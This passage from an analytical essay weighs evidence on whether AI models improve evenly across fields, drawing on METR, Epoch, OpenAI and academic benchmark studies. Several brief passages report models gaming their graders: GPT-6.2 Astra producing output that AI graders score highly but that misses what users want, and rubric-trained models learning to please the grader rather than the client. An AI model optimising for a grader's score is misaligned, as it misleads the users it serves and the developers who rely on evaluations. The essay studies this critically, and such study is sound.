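Some users say that models have lost abilities. Altman conceded that GPT-5.2's writing had worsened. Futurism's *Regression to Mean* cites the data scientist Mehul Gupta, who reviewed GPT-5.2 and also found worse translation and inconsistent behaviour across tasks.

GPT-6.2 Astra drew similar criticism in November 2026. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, a fault he had thought developers were past. Most of the feedback he saw was negative, although the model led or tied for the lead on several benchmarks. At the launch, Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with".

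Mowshowitz finds the model very good at producing output that an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user meant. If training with automatic graders caused this, it made the model worse at something the graders didn't measure. The graded claim predicts only slower progress in such areas, not a decline.

There may not have been a decline, however. Every's reviewers noticed in September that GPT-6 Astra added unnecessary text and interface elements, so the fault may predate version 6.2. Mowshowitz also quotes a result from the research firm SemiAnalysis that fits badly with the complaints. On a test of alignment, version 6.2 scored 37.6%, against 9.3% for the previous best model. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks in which it asked for permission before acting. A model might do that in a well-defined insurance task and still go beyond what the user wanted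 when a request is vague, but complaints alone don't show how often it does so.

### How far self-reports can miss

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR experiment that compared what users believed with what happened. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on software projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average. For each task, a simulated coin toss determined whether the programmer could use AI, mostly Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in a code editor.

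For a task that took 100 minutes without AI, the programmers expected to need 76 minutes with it. After the study, they believed they had needed 80, but the measured time was 119. Forecasts from experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, at about 61 and 62 minutes. The programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, even though coding is the field in which AI companies invest most heavily.

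The slowdown was measured in early 2025 and isn't evidence about the models of late 2026. When METR (2026) ran the trial again from August 2025, AI shortened tasks by 18% for ten of the original programmers and by 4% for 47 new ones. Both estimates were uncertain enough to allow for a 9% slowdown. METR thinks the real savings were larger, because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial that they didn't want to do without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models bring "material acceleration" but that this kind of trial no longer measures it reliably.

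The first trial also gives reason to doubt the doubling of value in METR's survey. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier error, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Anthropic had the same problem when its employees credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions. It followed up each claim and found that the model had contributed, but less than the employees had thought or in a different way.

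Users do seem to have some idea of where AI helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's second trial, estimates a 6% speedup overall and a 12% speedup on tasks that programmers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. Users could also compare two releases correctly if they overestimated every model by the same amount, but there is little reason to think the error stays the same when a new release gets a lot of publicity.

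User reports can show that models have improved in a field nobody tests, especially when the reports include a result others can inspect, such as a deciphered letter. But they don't show how large that gain is relative to gains in other fields. The graded claim depends on that comparison, and there is no common measure for comparing Church's six hours with a cipher to a lawyer's satisfaction with a draft contract.

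### Why honest users disagree

Even if a new model improved equally at everything, users would have very different impressions of it. Suppose it multiplies the odds of success on every task by twenty. A user whose success rate rises from 10% to 69% thinks the model has been transformed. Another, whose rate rises from 95% to 99.7%, hardly notices. A third, with much harder tasks, sees a rise from 0.1% to 2% and concludes that the model still can't do the job. The researcher who reported very rapid improvement in 2025 gave a similar explanation, saying that the research notes happened to be about as difficult as the best models could manage.

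Some of the disagreement comes from people using different models, as Karpathy pointed out about free voice assistants and paid coding agents. Researchers' work also tends to resemble the tasks that developers train models on. A physicist who finds that models have improved at everything may spend much of the day writing analysis code and deriving equations. Historians or social workers who have used the same models for as long might report something different, but METR's survey couldn't show this because it sampled technical workers.

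Users can also mistake better tools for better models. During 2025 many programmers moved from chat windows to agents that could open files, run programs and correct their own errors. A model can accomplish more with these tools even if its underlying abilities stay the same. Someone who has spent a year learning what to ask for will also get better answers from an unchanged model. For example, the security start-up's scanner improved considerably after the summer of 2024, but the founder credited ordinary engineering. A customer who saw only the finished product could easily have credited the models.

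Successes are easier to notice than failures, partly because the person who saves time by using AI may not be the one who has to deal with its mistakes. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data on 22,000 programmers from the software company Faros AI. Individual programmers continued to show gains, but bugs and the time their colleagues spent reviewing code grew several times faster than those gains.

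## Have gains been larger in coding and mathematics than in other fields?

Gains have probably been larger in coding and mathematics than in other fields, though the evidence is better for coding than for mathematics. On a well-known test of fixing software bugs, models' odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) have grown nearly sixfold a year. On written office and business tasks, the odds have grown by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.5 a year. But these figures come from different tests with different graders, and none of the studies behind them compares coding on equal terms with a field that labs haven't targeted.

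### Progress sped up when reasoning models arrived

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines four measures of progress: Epoch's overall capability index, METR's time horizon, an index that combines several mathematics tests, and WeirdML V2, on which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch tried eight curves on each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the scores of later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It ranked the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the following six months, so a close fit to past data was not enough for a curve to rank well.

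On three of the measures, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact rate of improvement is uncertain. The cause is also uncertain, because developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at about the same time.

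Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a coding test that a program can score. If easy checking were enough to produce faster gains, progress on this test should have sped up too. Epoch suggests that the test's unusual restrictions explain the lack of acceleration. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. If Epoch is right, the pace of gains depends on how closely a task resembles the ones that models practise on, even within coding. However, Epoch has only about one year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change of pace.

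Epoch warns that the three measures on which progress accelerated are based mostly on programming and mathematics, and that progress may not have accelerated in fields where answers are hard to check. Its study is good evidence of acceleration in coding and mathematics, but it does not track progress over time in law, medicine or management for comparison.

### Time horizons on nine benchmarks

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, compares fields using nine existing benchmarks. METR estimated how long people would need for the tasks in each and calculated leading models' 50% time horizons. The horizons for science questions, contest mathematics, competitive programming and METR's own software tasks were all between 50 minutes and a little over 200, and were doubling every two to six months. The doubling time was about three months on a mock version of AIME,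 an American mathematics contest for school students, and about four months on METR's software tasks.

One of the two fields that looked different was computer use, in which a model operates websites and desktop programs. Its horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than those in software and reasoning, but they were growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. OSWorld, which introduced one of the two computer-use tests, found inaccurate mouse clicks in 75% of the failures it examined. But trouble seeing the screen can't be the whole reason for the short horizons, because they were similarly short on WebArena, where models could read the page's underlying code. Labs were also targeting computer use, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had launched agents for it by early 2025.

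The other was self-driving, where the horizon of Tesla's system doubled only about every 20 months. Tesla has worked on driving for years, so neglect can't explain the slow pace. But the system isn't a general language model, and METR had to use an entirely different method to measure it, so the result is weak evidence about whether language models improve outside their targeted domains.

METR also looked at questions about videos and decided that time horizon was the wrong measure for them. Models did almost as well on long videos as on short ones, probably because a question about an hour-long film may depend on only a few moments of it. The science test GPQA had a similar problem once models became good at it. The best models failed about as often on quick questions as on slow ones, so METR could not reliably estimate their time horizons.

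Even the better estimates are rough. Several benchmarks had no records of how long people took. For the contest questions, METR's Thomas Kwa estimated times partly from his own experience of taking the exam. For benchmarks with only an overall published score, METR assumed that models' success rates fell with task length as steeply as on its own software tasks.

The larger weakness is the choice of fields. METR points out that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that these benchmarks barely test the main skills of either. It also suspects that people build benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon. Benchmarks chosen this way would show fast gains in nearly every field they cover, even if models were not improving at the work they leave out.

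### Thousands of ordinary work tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT, 2026) covers far more occupations. The researchers started with the US government's catalogue of occupational tasks and kept those on which, by GPT-4's estimate, a language model would save at least a tenth of the time. They then used GPT-5 to write realistic examples. In one, a restaurant's payment system has failed and someone must write out three bills for a table of five, with half-price starters and different taxes on food and alcohol.

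Americans recruited online graded answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. The graders had worked in the occupation for at least six months, and the researchers didn't tell them that AI had written the answers. The graders scored each answer from 1 to 9, where 7 meant that a manager would accept the work without edits as minimally sufficient.

By July 2026 the group had 60,845 marks on 6,648 tasks. Across all models, 60% of answers were at least minimally sufficient, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Among leading models, the success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Success rates rose by 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year, depending on the length of the task.

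Mertens and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 job families, including law, management, health care and computing. When they compared older and newer models on the same tasks, the newer models had improved by a similar amount in most families. This suggests that models were not getting better mainly at technical work.

This study is the best evidence that gains have been even across fields, but its design leaves out most of what developers have been improving in coding. The researchers asked for answers of no more than 700 words and put all the necessary information in the prompt. The models couldn't open files, run programs or correct their work after a failed test. The software engineering tasks therefore involved only writing about software, and a model that had learned to repair a large program would gain little from that skill. The study compares fields by how well models give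 short written answers, which models have been trained to do since the first chatbots.

The choice of tasks may have evened out the results further, because it excluded work that GPT-4 had classified as unsuitable for a language model. August 2025 was also early in the growth of RL environments, so a gap between fields could have opened since then.

The low pass mark is less of a problem, because the published estimates suggest that models have improved at good work about as much as at adequate work. On tasks that take an hour, the odds of reaching the minimal standard were about 1.4 times as high for models from 2025 as for earlier models. The ratio was also about 1.4 for average quality, and 1.5 for superior quality.

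### Why doubling times can mislead

In the first version of the workplace study, from April 2026, Mertens and colleagues had 17,205 marks and estimated that the length of task models could do at a given success rate doubled every 3.8 months. With the larger sample, the estimate fell to 2.7 months. Both doubling times appear shorter than METR's figure for software, which, taken at face value, means models were improving faster at ordinary office work than at programming.

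The comparison fails because task length affects difficulty much more in one study than in the other. On the workplace tasks, doubling the length cuts the odds of success by about 9%, so a model needs only a slight improvement to succeed at two-hour tasks as often as it did at one-hour tasks. On METR's software tasks, doubling the length cuts the odds by about 45%, so the same gain requires a much larger improvement.

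The order of the two results reverses when both are converted into yearly changes in the odds of success on a task of fixed length. The workplace estimate implies that the odds grew by a factor of 1.5 a year, while three doublings a year on METR's software tasks imply a factor of about six. The fall in doubling time from 3.8 to 2.7 months came mostly from a flatter relationship between task length and success in the larger sample, and partly from faster improvement. Mertens and colleagues recognise the problem and prefer to judge progress by the change in success rates.

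### Bug fixing, business cases and law

A separate series of bug-fixing scores agrees with the converted METR figure. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a review of eight years of language models, tracks scores on SWE-bench Verified from October 2024 to July 2026 and estimates that the odds of solving a problem multiplied by 5.8 each year. The estimate uses 14 results, some reported by the companies that made the models. The faulty problems that OpenAI found before abandoning this test would lower scores, while solutions leaked into training data would raise them, so the error could be in either direction.

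Language models have improved more slowly at business analysis, though still a great deal. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) turns 238 business-school cases into 615 questions. Some involve valuing a company, while others call for advice, such as whether a hospital should promote a brilliant doctor who works badly with colleagues. A language model marks each answer against a checklist drawn from the instructor's solution. Schools have to license the cases, so models are less likely to have been trained on them.

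The researchers gave the same questions to four OpenAI models that span about two years. GPT-4 Turbo, the oldest, satisfied 63.9% of the criteria on average, and GPT-5.4 satisfied 87.2%. The share of answers that met every criterion rose from 13.2% to 47.6%, so the odds of a complete answer grew about 2.4-fold a year.

These gains extended beyond calculation. Under partial credit, scores rose by 29.0 points on numerical questions and 20.8 points on non-numerical ones. When an answer had to meet every criterion, scores rose more on the non-numerical questions, by 36.2 points against 30.4. All twelve disciplines with at least 15 questions improved by ten points or more under partial credit. These results are hard to reconcile with a strict version of the narrow claim, unless OpenAI trained its models on all kinds of business analysis.

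The timing fits the graded claim better. About 17 of the 23 points came between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1, neither of which is a reasoning model. GPT-5 added about four points, and GPT-5.4 about two. So scores on business cases were levelling off in the same period that Epoch found faster progress in coding and mathematics. Patel and colleagues attribute the slowdown to scores nearing the ceiling. That is plausible for partial credit, but less so for complete answers. GPT-5.4 still gave complete answers less than half the time, an improvement of only 1.1 points over GPT-5.

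Patel and colleagues found the same pattern in Anthropic's models. Claude Fable 5, a much larger model marketed mainly for software engineering, scored 88.0% with partial credit, while the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4%. Fable gave complete answers to 50.9% of the questions and Sonnet to 49.6%, a difference well within the margin of error. They provisionally conclude that training a model for software engineering doesn't necessarily improve it at this kind of work. The remaining criteria may instead reflect the habits of particular instructors, in which case a better analyst would not score higher. Some improvement was still possible, since choosing the best of three models' answers to each question would have scored 92.8%.

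Law has a shorter record. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), a study of legal services, reports that the pass rate on Legal Research Bench, where an answer must pass every check, rose from 48% in July 2026 to 55% in October. If that pace continued for a year, the odds of passing would roughly triple, but one quarter is too short to establish a trend. Older legal tests use other tasks and scoring rules, so their scores cannot be joined into a longer series to measure a rate of improvement.

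### How much of the gap could come from the graders?

On the log-odds scale, bug fixing improved about twice as fast as complete business answers and about four times as fast as workplace tasks. Some of that difference may come from how the work is graded. Running a test suite gives the same result every time, but people disagree about what counts as good work, which makes progress look slower than it is.

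*GDPval*, an OpenAI project by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, asked professionals in 44 occupations to compare models' work with that of human experts, without telling them which was which. Two graders reached the same verdict 71% of the time, which is about what one would expect if each grader got one verdict in six wrong. At that error rate, a true rise in success from 50% to 80% would look like a rise from 50% to 70%, and the odds of success would appear to grow by a factor of 2.3 instead of 4.

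Noise of this size could account for much of the twofold gap and a good part of the fourfold one. The tests also differ in how much their tasks vary in difficulty. If most of the bugs in a test are about equally hard, a modest improvement lets a model solve many more of them, and its score rises sharply. The same improvement raises the score much less on a test whose tasks range from trivial to nearly impossible.

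GDPval doesn't show how large the gap is. Its headline trend combines all the occupations, so it doesn't show whether models improved faster on software developers' tasks than on nurses' or lawyers'. Overall, OpenAI's models improved roughly linearly on GDPval, and the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons.

Models made broad gains in general knowledge before the current wave of reinforcement learning. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in dozens of academic subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, so the odds of a correct answer about doubled each year. Models improved mostly by learning from more text, and the gain was about as fast as the later one on business cases. Bug fixing has improved much faster than either.

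### Vision is behind, but recent gains are large

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), published by a team at Google in November 2026, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models. The strongest models' remaining mistakes could reflect neglect in training, but they aren't clear evidence of it.

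Similarly, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53% of 8,573 failures on visual puzzles to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. Both tests exaggerate the role of vision in models' mistakes generally, because this one consists of visual puzzles and 58% of Kelly and colleagues' questions include an image. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, which removed the tasks on which models no longer fail.

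Most importantly, these figures measure performance rather than improvement, and vision has recently improved quickly. The exam groups its questions into sets of four close variants, and its strictest score is the share of sets on which a model would get every variant right four times in a row. On the visual sets, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 30.5% and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 62.4%. On the sets that involve arithmetic and following exact rules, the score rose from 70.8% to 83.3%. Between OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, scores rose from 73.9% to 90.2% on vision and from 92.5% to 98.3% on arithmetic and rules.

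In percentage points, scores rose far more in vision than in arithmetic for both pairs of models. In odds, the Anthropic models still gained more in vision, but the OpenAI models gained more in arithmetic. The OpenAI models' larger gain in arithmetic means little, because GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of a perfect score there by less than one set out of 40. Neither model improved much at questions about language and common sense, where Astra stayed at 88.9% and Fable rose from 81.5% to 83.3%. With only 18 such sets, the test could easily have missed a real improvement.

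Kelly and colleagues also varied how long models could think. When they reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score fell by 42.4 points on arithmetic and rules but by only 3.1 points on vision. This suggests a reason for uneven gains that has little to do with which subjects developers care about. Training a model to reason at length helps when an answer can be worked out in steps, but much less when the model has misread the image. Vision must then have improved for some other reason, perhaps better training on images.

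Vision is also too broad to count as a single field. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides it into 21 abilities. GPT-6 Astra led outright in 11 of them but trailed Qwen-3.8-Max in colour perception. A developer could focus on reading documents or clicking buttons, both of which office agents need, and neglect other visual skills.

None of these studies tracks performance across several generations of models in literary writing, less widely spoken languages or forecasting. Medicine appears only among the workplace tasks. The table below therefore includes few fields where developers have put in little effort, though those fields would best test the graded claim. Its effort ratings describe late 2025 and 2026, so they fit the earlier periods only loosely. Changes in odds are only roughly comparable between rows, as described above.

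| Field and test | Period | Rate of gain | Training effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing, SWE-bench Verified | October 2024 to July 2026 | Odds multiplied by 5.8 a year | High |
| Software and research tasks, METR | 2024 to early 2025 | Horizon doubled about every 4 months; odds multiplied by about 6 a year | High |
| Machine-learning code, WeirdML V2 | Up to April 2026 | Steady, with no detectable acceleration | High for coding, but probably low for the test's restricted conditions |
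| Contest mathematics, mock AIME | Up to mid-2025 | Horizon doubled about every 3 months | High |
| Computer use, OSWorld and WebArena | Up to mid-2025 | Horizon grew about as fast as in software, from a much lower level | High |
| Business cases, complete answers | About two years, to GPT-5.4 | Odds multiplied by about 2.4 a year, with little gain at the end | Medium for finance, low for management |
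| Short written tasks in 22 job families | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | Odds multiplied by about 1.5 a year; similar in most families | Mixed |
| Legal research | July to October 2026 | Pass rate rose from 48% to 55% | Medium |
| Simple visual questions, GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | September to November 2026 | Consistent success rose from 73.9% to 90.2% | Unknown |
| Self-driving, Tesla | Up to mid-2025 | Horizon doubled about every 20 months | High at Tesla, but not a language model |

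## How fast have models improved at work that cannot be checked automatically?

Models have become better at judgment tasks, where only a skilled person can assess the result or the result takes a long time to appear. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how fast. The most recent evidence comes from two studies of AI research work, which METR and OpenAI published in November 2026. Both found that models do worse at open-ended work than at tasks with a clear pass mark. A model can be weak at a task and still be improving at it quickly, so these results don't show that progress is slow, although some press reports took them as a sign of it.

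### METR's longer tasks

By early 2026 METR's time-horizon tasks had become too easy for the best models. Most of the tasks had taken human contractors eight hours or less, and METR described even an expanded set as "nearly saturated". The tasks were also unusually tidy, since a program could score them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results were substantially worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

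*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new results on 20 November. METR had added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. The best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). The length of task that models could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. METR's earlier plot had shown a doubling about every four months, so the trend held, and the small difference could easily come from the change of tasks.

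Most of the human working times in the new set are estimates, which makes the level less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in human times matter in METR's original analysis. If the times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, a model's horizon would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if the error grows with the length of the task, for instance because METR recruited stronger people for its harder tasks. Errors in estimates for tasks that nobody has timed could also grow with task length.

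### Designing evaluations and scoring arguments

METR also tested models on two kinds of judgment task that matter for automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments, and did so less well than people.

Press accounts of the design task are hard to reconcile. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 now perform "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Faisal gives both results but introduces them by saying that no model cleared the bar. Both results could be correct if clearing the bar only requires a competent design, since a competent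 evaluation would still be of no use to METR if it measured something METR already tests.

On either reading, models improved at designing evaluations over the year. METR would have missed this improvement if it had recorded only whether a design was useful, because the score would have been zero at both dates. But nobody knows how far apart "clearly below" and "borderline above" are, so the ratings can't show how fast models are improving or be compared with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

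Faisal nevertheless concludes that AI is improving "far slower" where nobody can say what good work looks like. The results he describes don't support this, since they mostly show that models perform worse on such work, not that they are improving more slowly. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that judgment tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish. METR's new set of tasks includes only a few that require judgment.

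The argument-scoring task is probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a set of rated arguments that METR (2026) also used to test Opus 5.5 before its release. The task has a human baseline, so the models' shortfall on it is easier to interpret than a staff rating.

METR's other tests of Anthropic's models give no rate of improvement for open-ended work either. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR's summary for Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) describes later tests of models on Sunlight, in which an agent researches an open-ended question and writes a report. By the autumn, METR (2026) considered Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". It based this mainly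 on a contest to train a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic, which also had the chance to edit METR's summary. METR did not extend this judgement to work that is hard to verify, and it thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has more data than METR on ordinary research work, because its researchers hand thousands of tasks to coding agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how often the agents succeed. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that, without human help, the agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

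The odds of success therefore nearly tripled. If the later figure is for October, the odds were growing about sixfold a year, as fast as on SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing test. Two measurements are too few to establish a trend, but they don't suggest that progress on real research tasks is slow.

Success varied widely with the type of task. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) found that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. Both kinds of work belong to AI research, which developers are trying hard to automate, so a single effort rating for the whole field would hide most of this variation. Ease of checking doesn't explain the result, because a program can test inference code at least as easily as it can tell whether an agent has understood a troubled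 training run. The coding tasks may be harder because a change to inference code has to work with a lot of other software, while monitoring often means looking for a few familiar signs of failure.

### Researchers change what they delegate

Researchers also give agents different work as the agents improve. A report OpenAI published in September under the same main title sorts agents' output by type of research activity. In January, most of the output was code for experiments and infrastructure. By August, all categories had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs. Researchers were also delegating longer and higher-level tasks. One team had stopped holding office hours for colleagues with technical problems because agents had become so good at solving them.

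This shift can hide progress. Suppose an agent's success rate rises from 50% to 70% on easy two-hour tasks and from 10% to 30% on hard ones. If researchers at first delegate nine easy tasks for every hard one and later delegate equal numbers of each, the overall success rate rises only from 46% to 50%, even though the agent has improved by 20 points on both kinds of task.

The bias can also run the other way. Researchers learn what agents are good at and stop giving them other tasks, which raises the success rate even if the agents don't improve. Grouping tasks by human working time, as OpenAI does, removes only part of either bias, because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty.

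In the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to decide whether each delegated task had succeeded, and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates on the remaining tasks generally rose between January and July. But outcomes are most likely to be uncertain when the quality of the work is hard to judge, so these figures probably underrepresent judgment tasks, for which evidence is scarcest.

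People also did much of the judging. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output, though this may understate how much researchers rely on agents for planning, because a good plan takes far fewer words than the code to carry it out. But OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

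### Ramez Naam's comparison

The author and investor Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that models perform far worse on real work than benchmarks suggest. He compares the time horizons implied by benchmarks with horizons calculated from tasks inside OpenAI and Google. For the benchmark figure, he converts a model's score on Epoch AI's overall capability index into an estimated METR horizon. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The internal horizons are about nine minutes at Google and 12 to 16 minutes at OpenAI, depending on an adjustment.

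Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks' bias towards well-defined problems that a program can score. METR agrees that benchmarks have this bias, and expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. So a large gap is not surprising, but its size is much less certain than Naam's ratios suggest.

One reason is that he uses an 80% success rate. Naam mentions the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, whereas a researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that has no fix or to make a bad idea work. If 15% of delegated tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its time horizon would look very short even if it were excellent at the possible tasks.

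Horizons of around ten minutes are also hard to measure precisely. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 METR tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take two. If that is also true of tasks inside companies, a slight improvement in a model could move its horizon from five minutes to 25.

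The gap is smaller at a 50% success rate. OpenAI's agents finish a little under half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, and METR finds that the best models can finish tasks that take about a week. If METR's figure uses its usual 50% rate, a 40-hour week is about 13 times the three hours at the middle of OpenAI's range, which is still a large gap but less than half of Naam's.

Naam also presents much larger ratios, of 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google. These compare the internal horizons with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the leading models on 1 September, rather than with the same model's horizon. The estimate is well above the 16 hours at which METR considered its earlier measurements unreliable.

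He also records the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of its competitors, in which case data from OpenAI and Google would understate what the best models do in practice. This is hard to test, because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data. METR's study of research at Anthropic, from earlier in November, suggested that AI might be doubling the company's pace of progress, but Anthropic had METR redact what Naam calls the most compelling evidence. Critics have also questioned whether Epoch's index is the right measure to convert.

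Naam's most important claim about uneven gains is that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts implied, and Faisal reports that the gap has roughly tripled since June. METR's measured trend explains only part of that increase. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by a factor of 2.2 in four months, and the gap would have grown by less because OpenAI's own horizon was also rising. The rest must come from the forecasts and conversions, which rise faster than METR's trend, or from changes in what researchers delegate.

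Time horizon may also be the wrong measure for this kind of work. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of success on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs. Price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes, so time horizon may suit such work no better than it suited METR's video questions.

### How developers train on judgment tasks

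Developers can now train a model on tasks that have no automatic check, using rubrics that they pay professionals to write. For a legal memo, a lawyer might award five points for citing the right statute and three for noticing a missed deadline, and deduct ten for an invented precedent. The model writes many memos, a second language model scores each one against the rubric, and training makes memos like the highest-scoring ones more likely. Where experts can recognise good work but can't list what makes it good, they compare pairs of answers instead, and the developer trains a grading model to predict which answer they would prefer.

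Rubrics let developers target work that is hard to check, but they are imperfect substitutes for a real check. A memo can satisfy every criterion and still give bad advice. A model may also learn to produce what the grader rewards instead of what the client needs, and Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra. A model that scores arguments worse than people do, as in METR's result, will reward the wrong arguments when a developer uses it as a grader. As models become better at grading, developers can train them more effectively on many other judgment tasks, which could speed up progress in fields that seem unrelated to grading.

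### One curve or two?

Researchers disagree about whether skills that are hard to check improve along with the rest. In June 2026, Anthropic said that the skills it tracks in its models rise together. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that hard-to-check skills follow a separate, lower curve. The two views are partly compatible, because two curves can rise together with one well below the other. Computer use followed that pattern in METR's comparison of fields, where its time horizons were much shorter than those for software but grew at a similar rate.

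Forecasts depend on whether the time horizon for real work is growing more slowly than the horizon on METR's tasks, as well as being shorter. If models improve as fast at real research tasks as at METR's, a gap of 13 to 41 times means a delay of 13 to 19 months. Models would then do about as well on real work in early 2028 as they do on benchmarks now. If the horizon for real work doubles only once a year, the gap will be about 25 times wider in two years than it is today.

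Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised by the models' shortfall on METR's open-ended tasks, but that researchers need to do much more work to understand it. The shortfall shows that a gap exists, but not that it is growing. The most direct evidence that it is growing is Naam's comparison over a few months, while the near-tripling of the odds at OpenAI is evidence against this.

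Dwarkesh Patel, who had doubted in 2025 that models generalise well, changed his mind in November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics. Mathematics is an encouraging precedent because finding a proof can take considerable judgment about which approach to try, even though checking the proof is mechanical. Models evidently acquired some of that judgment by practising on problems with clear answers. AI research resembles mathematics when an experiment gives a clear result within hours, as in METR's contest to train a small model quickly. It resembles mathematics less when a researcher chooses a direction that will take a year to prove right or wrong, because a model gets far fewer chances to learn from the outcome.

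OpenAI could help decide between these views by giving its newest model the tasks its researchers delegated in March. That would remove the effect of changing tasks, and the company could report results separately for work that is easy to check and work that is hard to check. METR could mix evaluation designs from old models, new models and people, and have its staff score them without knowing the source of each. Either test would have to cover several releases. After four months, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would be only about a quarter longer than one that doubles every five months, a difference well within the uncertainty of current measurements. After two years, it would be nearly four times as long.

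## Why do scores on different tests rise together?

A model that beats its rivals at fixing software usually also beats them at science questions, contest mathematics and office tasks. This pattern fits the claim that models gain about equally everywhere, but it has two possible causes. Training may raise one ability that every test depends on, as in Epoch AI's "deep" world, or developers may work on many separate abilities at once, as in its "contingent" world. If developers ignored a field, models would fail to improve in it for that reason only in the contingent world.

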